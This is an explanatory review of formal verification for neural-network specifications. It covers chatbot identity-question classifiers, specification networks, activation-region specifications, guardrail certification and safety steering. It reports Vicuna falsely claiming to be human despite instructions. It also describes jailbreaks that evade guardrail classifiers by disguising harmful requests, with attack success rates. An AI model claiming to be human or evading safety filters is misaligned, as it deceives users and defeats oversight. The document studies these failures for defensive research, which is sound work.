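Casadio and colleagues tried to build sets that contain rephrasings as well as swapped words, for a requirement with legal weight. Some laws forbid chatbots to mislead people about being machines, so a chatbot has to recognise when a user asks whether it is one, however the question is phrased. Their main dataset, R-U-A-Robot, contains 6,800 short English texts. In 2,720 of them the user asks whether the other party is a machine, as in "I'm a man, what about you?". Another 680 are ambiguous, and the group counted these as identity questions as a precaution. The remaining 3,400 are other sentences.

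A classifier has to tell the two kinds apart. The group's software, ANTONIO, builds the specification in these steps:

1. **Perturb.** Take an identity question and produce variants. Some have typing errors ("Are you a robt?"), some have a word dropped, repeated or moved, and in later experiments a language model rephrases the whole sentence.
2. **Embed.** A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into an embedding, ideally with similar sentences close together. The classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence.
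3. **Rotate.** Turn the coordinate axes so that they line up with the directions in which the embedded sentences vary most.
4. **Enclose.** In each coordinate, take the smallest and the largest value among the original and its variants. These limits define a box in 30 dimensions, which the group calls a hyper-rectangle.
5. **Verify.** Ask a verifier whether the classifier answers "identity question" at every point of the box.

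Rotation matters because upright boxes fit slanted clouds of points badly. Suppose three variants are at (1, 1), (2, 2.1) and (3, 2.9). The upright rectangle around them has an area of 3.8, most of it far from any of the three. Rotating the rectangle to align with the diagonal reduces the area to about 0.4. The smallest convex shape containing the points would fit better still, but the computation needed to find it grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

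The fourth step creates what the group calls the *embedding gap*. Most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can invert the embedding to list the sentences inside a box. A verifier can therefore prove a property of a box without anyone knowing which sentences it contains.

Two measures keep track of this. *Verifiability* is the share of boxes for which the verifier finds a proof. *Generalisability* estimates how much language the boxes capture: generate a large set V of new variants, embed them, and compute

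(number of members of V that lie in at least one box) ÷ (number of members of V).

For the first experiments, V contained 144,500 variants of the identity questions, each with small random changes to letters or words. The classifier had two layers and classified 93.6% of its test sentences correctly. Casadio and colleagues compared rectangles built from word changes with cubes built around each question without any knowledge of language. They used ERAN, a fast but incomplete verifier, and also ran Marabou, a complete verifier developed from *Reluplex*, on some of the sets.

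| Input sets around the identity questions | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 88.67% | not reported | 1.95% |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Rectangles from word changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| One large box around all of them | 0.00% | not reported | 50.91% |

The small cubes are nearly empty, and many may contain no sentence except the one at the centre, yet they would look like a success in any paper that reported only verifiability. Cubes ten times as wide contain over a third of the variants, but almost none of these cubes has a proof. The word rectangles have about the same average volume as the wide cubes, but they contain more variants and more of the rectangles have proofs, so shape matters as well as size. They contain nearly as many variants as the one large box, which has more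 than 10^19 times their volume.

The 47.67% is the share of new sentences that fall inside any of the 3,400 rectangles, including the 88% for which Marabou found no proof. Casadio and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the share inside *verified* rectangles. The test was also lenient, because V includes the same kinds of word changes, to the same questions, that produced the rectangles.

Training helped a good deal when the group searched each rectangle for the point where the classifier did worst and trained on those points. Marabou then proved 45.12% of the word rectangles, while accuracy on the test sentences dropped by about one percentage point. Only adding the variants to the training data left the figure at 11.30%. The shape and verifier mattered too. On a second collection, where the classifier has to spot medical questions, the verifier CORA proved 29% of the rectangles but 56%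 of the corresponding zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner of the 2024 verification competition, proved 88% of the rectangles.

### Does the rectangle contain the right sentences?

Everything so far assumes that the variants mean the same as the original. Two people checked this by judging 290 pairs of originals and variants. One judge thought that 20% of the identity questions rephrased by the language model Vicuna no longer belonged to the class, and the other thought 24%. They often disagreed about which ones.

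In one failure, a user says they like to chat to a human and asks "are you one?". Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which a chatbot can answer without saying what it is. In another pair, the original question was whether feelings would make "you" a computer or a human, and the variant changed "you" to "it". Both judges found the two sentences very similar in meaning but agreed that the second was no longer an identity question. A single pronoun can determine whether a specification about disclosure applies, and general similarity of meaning is too coarse a measure to detect that.

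As a partial remedy, the group discarded variants whose embeddings pointed in a clearly different direction from the original's. This removed a third of Vicuna's rephrasings of identity questions. The filter relies on the same kind of embedding whose reliability is in doubt, and Casadio and colleagues note that its scores were more favourable than the human judgements.

They then repeated the experiment with all kinds of variants, including Vicuna's, but counted only sentences inside verified rectangles. With the special training and the filter, Marabou verified 21.89% of the rectangles for identity questions, and those rectangles contained 21.65% of the variants. For medical questions, both figures were above 70%.

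The group's third measure, *embedding error*, is the share of rectangles that contain a sentence of the wrong class. Among about 40,000 variants of sentences that are not identity questions, 101 fell inside proved rectangles, including "You a chump", and three rectangles were affected. Casadio and colleagues divide the three by all 3,400 rectangles and report an error of 0.09%. Only about 740 rectangles had a proof, and dividing by that number gives a fairer figure of 0.4%, which is still small. The medical rectangles had no errors.

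These counts include only the errors that were found, and testing more sentences could reveal others. They still show that a verified answer can be wrong. The verifier correctly proved that the classifier answers "identity question" throughout the rectangle, but that answer is wrong for "You a chump".

### What this proves about the chatbot

The proof establishes that a small classifier labels every list of 30 numbers in any of about 740 rectangles as an "identity question". It does not cover what the chatbot says next, and recognising the question does not guarantee an honest reply. When Casadio and colleagues skipped the classifier and simply instructed Vicuna to answer any question about its nature with "I am a large language model", it claimed to be human in at least five cases.

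They propose putting the classifier in front of the chatbot as a filter. Whenever the filter recognises an identity question, a simple program sends a fixed, truthful answer, and the message never reaches the language model. The verifier handles only the filter, so the size of the language model doesn't matter. This design also connects the proof to the requirement, because any message whose embedding falls in a proved rectangle gets the fixed answer, provided the surrounding software works. The answer is truthful because a person wrote it that way, and the language model's own honesty remains unspecified.

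Coverage is the weak point, because nearly four fifths of the tested variants fell outside the proved rectangles. The classifier still recognised 94% of the variants in a separate test set, but for most of them that test result is the only evidence. About one in six of the sentences it flagged in that set were false alarms.

The guarantee is also less useful than it sounds. The proof adds nothing for a message that has already arrived, because anyone can run the classifier and see its answer. The proof is useful for messages that nobody has tried, but because of the embedding gap, nobody can say in words which messages those are. The limits of a sentence rectangle are 60 numbers without units, unlike the aircraft specification's limits, which are in feet and radians. The only way to review the 60 numbers is to embed more sentences and see where they fall relative to the limits.

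Finally, R-U-A-Robot consists of isolated texts, and a filter that processes one message at a time cannot distinguish a sincere question from a line in a detective story.

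## Can a trained model supply the concept that the specification needs?

Boxes and semantic perturbation sets start from existing examples. A carmaker who wants a car to brake at every stop sign needs an input set that also contains signs nobody has photographed, and no usable formula over pixels describes that set. But neural networks recognise stop signs quite well, so a trained network could define the set instead.

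A trained model can supply the concept in two ways. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) puts a second network inside the specification, and the verifier analyses it together with the network being verified. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses trained models before the proof starts to turn an English request about one image into an ordinary numerical specification.

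### A network inside the formula

Let f be a network that takes a camera picture x and chooses between steering left, steering right, accelerating and decelerating. Xie and colleagues propose training another network, g, only to detect stop signs, and then requiring for every picture x:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

They call g a *specification network*. Their Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, NESAL, borrows its layout from Hoare logic, a notation for proving programs correct. A condition on the inputs comes first, then the runs of the networks, then a condition on inputs and outputs together:

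```
{ x1 = x2 }
y1 ← f(x1)  and  y2 ← g(x2)
{ if y2 = yes, then y1 = decelerate }
```

The first line gives both networks the same picture. A property can involve several specification networks and more than one run of the same network, so NESAL also covers robustness and fairness. NESAL's conditions are quantifier-free, like those of VNN-LIB.

To check such a property, Xie and colleagues translate f, g and the property into one formula. The formula has a variable for each unit of f and g, and relates it to the values of the previous layer. It also includes the input condition and the negation of the output condition, so a solution would describe a picture in which g detects a stop sign and f does something other than decelerate.

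The solver treats g as additional units. Xie and colleagues needed only modest changes to the verifier Marabou, mainly to let it accept several networks at once. The VNN-LIB standard of Roy and colleagues can also express such properties, though a 16 by 16 greyscale image requires 256 comparisons just to give f and g the same input.

Suppose the only input is x, the visible share of a stop sign from 0 to 1, and a car should stop whenever x is at least 0.3. The network f brakes when x is above 0.5, and g detects a sign when x is above 0.6. The property to prove is that f brakes whenever g detects a sign. A counterexample would need x to be both above 0.6 and at most 0.5, which is impossible, so the solver returns UNSAT and the property holds. The car still drives past every sign with x from 0.3 to 0.5. If f and g swapped thresholds, x = 0.55 would be a counterexample. The proof relates f only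 to g's detections and doesn't depend on where the real stop signs lie.

### Traffic signs and digits

Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on ten of the 43 classes in a collection of German traffic signs. The networks were tiny. For the first property below, the traffic-sign classifier had three hidden layers of 12 units, its specification network had three of 5 units, and the images were 16 by 16 pixels. Different classes and thresholds, with five repetitions, produced 2,200 verification tasks.

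| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g detects class c, f answers c | Counterexamples, apart from one timeout | Proved for every network |
| If g accepts the picture as typical and f answers c, then f is confident | Counterexamples throughout | Counterexamples throughout |
| f and g compute nearly the same outputs | Counterexamples throughout | Counterexamples throughout |

The many counterexamples are unsurprising, because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy these properties, and two separately trained networks will hardly ever have compatible decision boundaries across every possible combination of pixels. A counterexample to the first property also doesn't show which network is wrong. f may have failed to recognise a 7, or g may have classified random noise as a 7.

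The proofs are more surprising, because the first property puts no restriction on the picture, yet it held for all ten classes of traffic sign in all five repetitions. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution explains this. Another possibility is that g rejects every picture, which would make the property true whatever f does. Such a g could still look accurate, because it would be right 90% of the time if its class made up a tenth of the pictures. The paper reports neither the accuracy of the specification networks nor how often they accept a picture. It would be easy to rule this out by using the solver to search for any picture that g accepts and by running g on labelled photographs. Without these checks, the proofs are weak evidence that the method works.

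For the second property, g is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds digits well and most other pictures badly, so a small rebuilding error suggests that a picture is realistic. The autoencoder stands in for the missing definition of the inputs that f will receive in operation. When Xie and colleagues left it out, the counterexamples were often random noise and none looked like the original data. Including it produced pictures that a developer could learn from, which is the most convincing result in their paper. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, also describes the method as potentially useful for debugging, but points out that it does not measure how badly a network violates a property.

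The second property also shows how easily a formula can omit part of the intended requirement. Xie and colleagues describe the property as requiring f to classify realistic pictures *correctly* with high confidence, but the formula requires only high confidence, so a network that confidently classifies every digit as a 7 would satisfy it.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, come closer to a real car. One of their networks looks for red lights and stopped cars in dashcam pictures of 240 by 320 pixels, while another chooses between braking and accelerating. Their rule requires braking if there is a red light or a car in front. Both networks output probabilities, so the rule becomes a calculation:

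P(rule holds) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front)).

If the networks give 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The specification requires the result to stay above 0.5 for every picture in a small box around a test picture. A fast, incomplete verifier proved this for 96.82% of test pictures when each pixel value could change by up to 0.00001, for 82.64% at 0.0001 and for none at 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The failures may come from loose bounds rather than bad driving, but the proofs cover almost nothing beyond the test pictures. Marabou would be more exact, but it took 314 seconds per picture on a small digit classifier alone.

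### A detector that runs before the proof

Elboher and colleagues avoid the burden of verifying a second network. A user might ask whether a classifier still recognises a bird when something covers its beak. The beak is in a different place in every photograph, so no single box of pixel values covers the request. Their system grounds it in one photograph at a time:

1. A language model parses the request into an object ("bird beak") and one of nine operations, such as removing the object, adding noise to it or making it brighter.
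2. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a verbal description, draws a rectangle around the beak.
3. The user approves or rejects the rectangle.
4. A program writes a standard specification, in which only the pixels inside the rectangle may change and the classifier's answer must stay the same.
5. An unmodified verifier checks it.

The detector can be any size, because the verifier doesn't analyse it. People can also see its mistakes by checking, for example, whether a rectangle surrounds the bird's foot. They can't tell by looking at a specification network which pictures it will miss. However, each proof covers only one photograph. This method can't prove a stop-sign rule for all future pictures, because the detector needs an existing picture in which to find the sign.

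Elboher and colleagues tested the parts on bird photographs and on a table of German credit applications, and judged the results by hand. When parsing requests, the language models identified the right object or attribute in 85% to 98% of cases and the right operation in 95% to 100%, depending on the model and settings. Locating the object in the bird photographs was much harder, and the four configurations did so correctly in 23%, 38%, 55% and 55% of cases. At least one of them succeeded in 83% of cases, but achieving that rate would require knowing which of the four answers to trust. This step succeeded every time on the credit table, which needed no detector because "age" is always the same column.

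The 55% figure for images makes it hard to accept the abstract's claim that the translation is highly faithful to what users intend. The approval step can catch a wrong rectangle, but then the user gets no proof, and the safeguard depends on a person looking at every picture.

The specification can be wrong even when the rectangle is correct. The user asks whether the classifier is *correct* with the beak hidden, while the formula requires only that the answer not change. The bird classifier is right about 75% of the time, so for roughly a quarter of photographs a proof would certify that it keeps giving the same wrong answer. In the paper's credit example, one request is that the decision should not change for applicants younger than 50, but the parser in the experiments returns only an attribute and an action, so it omits the number 50. The parsing scores don't reflect such losses because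 they count only the object and the operation.

### Shared errors

An error in the specification network g affects every proof that uses g, while a wrong rectangle affects only one proof. If g misses a stop sign, the specification places no requirement on f, and if g classifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the specification requires f to brake for the balloon.

The misses of g matter more when f fails on the same images. For example, out of 10,000 photographs of stop signs, the driving network f might fail to brake for 100, and g might miss the sign in 100. A verifier can expose only those failures of f where g detects the sign. Suppose the developer corrects all of these failures and changes nothing else, and the proof then succeeds.

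| | Unrelated errors | Same hard pictures | Same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs where f fails | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Signs that g misses | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Signs where both go wrong | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Failures that the verifier can expose | 99 | 50 | 0 |
| Failures left after the proof | 1 | 50 | 100 |

In the first column, each network misses a random 1% of the signs, so the two share one error (1% of 1% of the signs). In the second, 200 of the signs are covered in snow, and each network misses a random half of these and no others, so they share about 50 errors. In the last column, they miss exactly the same signs, and the proof succeeds without any corrections. The verifier reports the same theorem in all three cases.

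In the middle column, the two networks never influence each other, but the difficulty of some pictures alone multiplies their shared errors by fifty. If the developer corrects f by retraining it to agree with g, the problem can get worse, because f may also learn g's mistakes.

If the proof succeeds, f can fail only at signs that g misses, so f's failure rate at real signs cannot exceed g's miss rate. The proof guarantees this bound, but someone still has to measure g's miss rate on photographs like those the car will encounter.

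### Who verifies g?

A proof about g would need a specification of what a stop sign looks like, which is what g was supposed to replace. A third network could supply that specification, but then somebody would have to verify the third network. Xie and colleagues offer no way to end this regress, but they suggest how people might obtain specification networks that deserve more trust.

One suggestion is to train g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture and training settings, to avoid systematic errors. In the same paper's digit experiment, however, both networks used the same hidden layers for the first property, three layers of ten units each.

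Software engineers have long tested the similar hope that separately written programs will fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs, written in three programming languages by AI agents using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the task. In recognising stop signs, the hard or ambiguous cases might include a sign under snow or a picture of a sign on a billboard.

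Separation still helps. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting achieved a little over 40% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sensibly concludes that using different vendors is weak evidence of independence, and that people should measure independence and repeat the measurement after every update. For f and g, this means counting the errors they share on labelled pictures. The paper also points out that adding more networks does not end the regress, because each one is still a learned verifier.

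Xie and colleagues give a better reply when they also propose public collections of specification networks, and reference networks from regulators or from certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV. For a single carmaker, g is of doubtful use, because a carmaker with enough labelled photographs to measure g's miss rate could use them to measure f directly. But if a regulator tested one detector very thoroughly, the same limit on failures would apply to every carmaker's network that provably satisfied it. The regress would then end in a large, expensive test that people can inspect and criticise. Publishing the detector would create a new risk, because developers could train their networks to satisfy it and nothing more.

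### If f were a language model and g a judge

On paper, the step to chatbots is short. Let f be a language model and g a judge that reads a prompt and a response:

for every prompt x, g(x, f(x)) = harmless.

NESAL can express this if the length of the response and the way of choosing tokens are fixed, because its final condition can link the output of one network to the input of another. The result would be a precise specification of a behaviour that has no geometric description in input space, but verifying it would not be feasible. The networks of Xie and colleagues had a few dozen hidden units each, whereas f and g would now have billions of parameters, and the formula would need another copy of f for every token of the response. The small sentence classifiers in the verification competition are far below this scale, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even the relation of these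 classifiers to safety-critical uses is unclear.

The other change concerns g, and faster verifiers would not fix it. A stop-sign detector has a much narrower job than a driving network, so people can test it more thoroughly. A judge of harmfulness has to handle chemistry, slang, fiction and every language the chatbot uses, which makes it about as complex as the chatbot. It has probably also learned from much of the same text. If f fails to recognise a disguised harmful request, g may miss it for the same reason, and the specification then accepts the answer.

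Evidence on shared errors among language models is discouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. We should expect a figure above 33%, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. It is more worrying that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

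Judges of different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a classifier-like judge that returns probabilities and writes no text, on grading essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, against 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. "Wrong" here means different from the human graders, who are not always right themselves, and none of the tests involved dangerous requests. Still, anyone who wants to use a judge as a specification should have to show that its errors differ from the chatbot's.

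A judge of truth would also be limited by its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong when it lacks the knowledge to recognise it. f could therefore be proved to satisfy such a judge and still have every misconception that the two share. Where the judge rejects the right answer, f would have to give a wrong one, even if f were the better model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, discusses robustness proofs for such components, but a robust judge can still be wrong.

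Neider, one of the inventors of specification networks, has since co-written a more cautious agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026). It keeps neuro-symbolic verification as one way to state properties that span neural and symbolic parts of a machine, but proposes using large models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles", with independent checks on whatever they produce. Much of the work on chatbots still uses judge models as oracles, applying them to finished responses and leaving them out of the proof. Other researchers look for the concept inside the network under test. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) link the internal states of an image classifier to concepts from a model trained on both pictures and text.

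## Can harmfulness be specified as a region of a model's activations?

A network that can tell an insult from a recipe has to turn the two into different numbers somewhere along the way. The intermediate numbers that a network computes are its *activations*. Most classifiers consist of an encoder, the many layers that turn an input x into a list of activations h(x), and a head, the last layer or two, which turns h(x) into an answer. Training pushes inputs with the same answer towards similar activations, so two toxic remarks with no word in common may end up close together. A specification writer could therefore pick a region R of activations to stand for a concept, and require:

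for every input x, if h(x) lies in R, then Ψ(N(x)) holds.

The activation region R can be as simple as a box, even if nobody could describe the inputs that land in it by pixels or tokens. Verification can also take much less computation, because a verifier can skip the encoder and check the head at every point of R. But R may not match the concept people have in mind, since the network itself determines which inputs land there.

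### Patterns of active neurons

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, tried this on handwritten digits because local robustness covers so little. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by clearly more than 0.05, the largest perturbation (ε) used for such images in the 2021 verification competition. Even if a verifier proved robustness within that distance of every training image, the proofs would cover none of the test images.

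Their replacement records only whether each ReLU neuron is on (its output is positive) or off. A *neural activation pattern* lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. To find the pattern for a digit, the group picks a share δ and runs the digit's training images through the network. The pattern requires a neuron to be on if it is on for at least that share of the images, and off if it is off for at least that share. In their smallest example, a network with six neurons sorts 20 points into two classes. Eight points of the first class produce + − − + − + (+ for on, − for off), and the other two produce + + − + − +, so the pattern leaves the second neuron free and fixes the other five. This pattern requires the fourth neuron to be on, but all ten points of the second class turn it off, so no input can follow both classes' patterns.

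Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern and shrinks the region. For the digit 1, the test images divided as follows:

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image following the pattern as a 1, however far the image is from the training images. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of that digit. The group also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two digits at once, whereas at δ = 1 they could construct such an image for any pair. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, no pattern held for all the images of a class, so they had to combine looser patterns with ordinary boxes. With the widest boxes, the verifier succeeded for at most three of seven photographs,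 and it checked only one wrong class for each.

Geng and colleagues describe the pattern as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but it defines the digit by the network's own activations. If the network mistakes a 7 with a short top bar for a 1, that 7 may well follow the pattern, and the proof will succeed even though the network's answer is wrong. A specification network may share some of its errors with the network under test, but here both sets of errors come from the same network. The only safeguard is the test on labelled images in the last column of the table.

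### Wheels, ears and trucks

Mangal and colleagues take the meaning from a second model instead. Their language, Con-spec, compares how strongly two concepts appear in an image. One specification requires wheels to be more strongly present than ears whenever a classifier labels an image "truck".

The concept strengths come from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which represents both as vectors in the same space. The vector for "metallic" is the average of the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object", and a concept's strength in an image is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The classifier, ResNet18, has its own activation space, so a fitted linear map (plus a constant) converts its 512 activations to CLIP's 512 numbers. "More wheels than ears" then becomes a linear inequality, because the length of the image's vector appears in both cosines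 and cancels. The classifier's head is also linear, so a solver needs only seconds.

Mangal and colleagues first drew a box around the activations of all images that the classifier labels "truck", and the solver found violations. The violations were smaller when the box enclosed only correctly labelled images, and smaller overall with 11 separate boxes. Two of these boxes had no violations, but each had shrunk to a single point. They compare the result to local robustness because the properties hold only in small regions, and they attribute many of the violations to noise in the boxes.

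CLIP also receives only the information that ResNet18 passes on. For example, CLIP recognises the plane in one photograph from the image itself, but ResNet18 labels it a ship. When ResNet18's activations were mapped into CLIP's space, the answer was also "ship". This limitation matters little for explaining why a classifier answered "truck", but a great deal for a safety filter, where the worry is what the filter fails to detect.

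### Boxes around toxic texts

Many chatbots run behind such a filter, a *guardrail classifier* that screens messages for harm. Developers usually judge these filters by red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful messages past them. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, wanted a proof instead. They trained three guardrails, starting from the older language models BERT and GPT-2 and from Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. In each of them, the encoder turns a text into a vector x and the head computes

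score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ rises steadily from 0 to 1. The guardrail flags any text whose score is above a threshold τ.

To define the harmful region, the group took 10,000 toxic texts from the ToxiGen dataset and enclosed their vectors in a rotated rectangle like those Casadio and colleagues drew around sentences. In a second version, they split the vectors into clusters and enclosed each cluster separately. The specification requires a score above τ at every point in a rectangle.

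Checking this doesn't take a solver. Interval propagation is exact for a single linear layer, so if coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the smallest possible value of z = w·x + b is

z_min = b + Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ),

and since σ always rises, the lowest score in the rectangle is σ(z_min). If that is above τ, the specification holds. Otherwise, the corner that produces z_min is a counterexample.

Suppose there are two activations, with w = (2, −3), b = 0 and τ = 0.5. Three toxic texts lie at (1, 0.2), (1.5, 0.6) and (2, 1). Their z values are 1.4, 1.2 and 1, and their scores are 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73, so the guardrail flags all three. The upright rectangle around them runs from 1 to 2 and from 0.2 to 1. Its lowest-scoring corner is (1, 1), where z is 2 − 3 = −1 and the score is 0.27. This corner is a counterexample, although no text lies there. The three points lie on a straight line, so a rotated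 rectangle shrinks to the segment between them, where the score never drops below 0.73, and the proof succeeds. But a fourth toxic text at (1.2, 1) would score only 0.35, which is below τ, so a region of any shape that contains all four texts would contain a counterexample.

### Why every rectangle failed

Kezins and colleagues used two thresholds for each guardrail. The "optimal" threshold best balances detections against false alarms on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among those 100 harmful texts. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one.

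| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Rectangles, either threshold | Counterexample | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| Gaussian mixture, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Gaussian mixture, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

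The group concludes that all three guardrails have mathematically proven "safety holes". But the fourth row shows that the result for the single rectangles was settled before any verification started, because each rectangle contains all 10,000 texts, including some that score below both thresholds, like the fourth text in the example. The counterexample shows only that the guardrail missed at least one of 10,000 toxic texts, which anyone can find out by running it on them. Kezins and colleagues report the low scores as confirmation that the holes are real, and they are, but the formal step adds nothing to what those scores already show.

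The result is less automatic for the clusters, because the clustering method can leave stray texts out. A counterexample could be a genuine miss or a point in a part of the region that contains no text. Nobody can tell which, because the embedding gap again prevents the group from turning the vector back into text.

Some of the misses are also debatable. In one published example, the prompt is a list of sexist remarks and the reply is a harmless ramble about news articles from Philadelphia. Whether the guardrail should have flagged this depends on whether "harmful" refers to the prompt or the reply. For the rectangle, that depends on which definition was used to label the data.

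A guardrail could provably meet this specification and still work badly. To see what the rectangles contain, the group rebuilt them from 9,900 toxic texts and checked whether 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts they had held back fell inside. GPT-2's single rectangle contained 83% of the harmful texts but also at least 40% of the harmless ones, all of which a guardrail would have to flag to meet the specification.

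Llama's rectangle contained only 23% of the held-out harmful texts, although it was by far the best guardrail on ordinary tests. Kezins and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a vast area. Much of the drop could come from the number of dimensions alone. If a new text is ranked with the 9,900 old ones along any one coordinate, it is equally likely to take each of the 9,901 places, and it falls outside the old texts' range only if it comes first or last. If the coordinates were independent, a new text would land inside the rectangle with probability (1 − 2/9,901)^d, where d is the number of coordinates. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and Llama has 4,096, so the probabilities would be 86% and 44%, even if both models represent harm equally compactly.

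### What the mixtures certify

The group's other kind of region has no edges. A *Gaussian mixture* describes the toxic vectors as one or more bell-shaped clouds, each with a weight π, a centre μ and a matrix Σ that records its spread. Before the sigmoid, the head is linear, so each cloud gives z a bell curve with mean m = w·μ + b and variance s² = wᵀΣw. A score of τ corresponds to z = t, where t = ln(τ / (1 − τ)). The certified probability is then the weighted share of the curves above t:

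Σ_c π_c · [1 − F((t − m_c) / s_c)],

where F is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. In the two-dimensional example, take one cloud centred on (1.5, 0.6), with variances 0.045 and 0.02 and no correlation. Then m is 1.2, s² is 4 × 0.045 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.36, and s is 0.6. With τ = 0.5, t is 0, which lies two standard deviations below the mean, so the certificate is 97.7%.

The calculation is exact for the fitted cloud, but prompts need not follow that cloud. At the optimal thresholds, BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful test texts, GPT-2 caught 85 and Llama caught all 100. The mixtures give 55%, 90% and 80%, which ranks the three guardrails differently. The counts may be too high, because the group chose the thresholds on those same texts. Still, counting how many of the 10,000 toxic texts score above τ would estimate the same quantity without assuming bell curves. The assumption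 is strongest for Llama, where the group had to treat the coordinates within each cloud as uncorrelated because a full covariance matrix has over eight million separate entries, far too many to estimate from 10,000 texts.

Lowering the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raises BERT's score from 55% to 100%, but it also raises false alarms on the test texts from 6 to 59 out of 100. A guardrail that flagged every message would score 100% too.

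All of these certificates cover only the last layer, which Kezins and colleagues list as a limitation. An attacker would target the encoder. If someone disguises a threat well enough, the encoder places it among the harmless texts, outside R, where the specification doesn't apply. A jailbreak could therefore have worked even if every rectangle had passed.

### Steering a model back into a safe region

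The same idea can serve to correct a chatbot while it writes. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn a *safety polytope*, a flat-sided region defined by K inequalities:

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K.

Here f is a list of features that a small extra layer computes from the model's activations, and each inequality requires f to lie on one side of a plane. Training on texts labelled safe or unsafe pushes the safe texts to the inner side of every plane and the unsafe texts beyond at least one. When the chatbot's activations leave the polytope, an algorithm moves them a few approximate steps towards the nearest activations that satisfy the inequalities before the model picks its next token.

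Chen and colleagues attacked three models with nine jailbreak methods. The polytope reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B, while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Some of the polytope's planes specialised without any labels for types of harm, with one responding most to kidnapping and another to bullying. These results suggest that the polytope captured something about harm.

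It is harder to say how much the polytope captured. An ordinary small network separated the labelled texts more accurately than the polytope for all three models but defended them less well, so accuracy on labelled texts is a poor guide to what happens when an algorithm moves the activations. Ministral-8B also produced incoherent text under many attacks, which itself lowers the attack success rate. Chen and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

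*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns regions with curved boundaries and uses a *control barrier function*, an idea from control engineering. This is a function b that is at least zero inside the safe region, together with a rule that limits how fast b may fall as the activations approach the edge. The paper gives a theorem that the rule keeps the activations in the region or moves them towards it, provided they change from one token to the next in the simple way the paper assumes.

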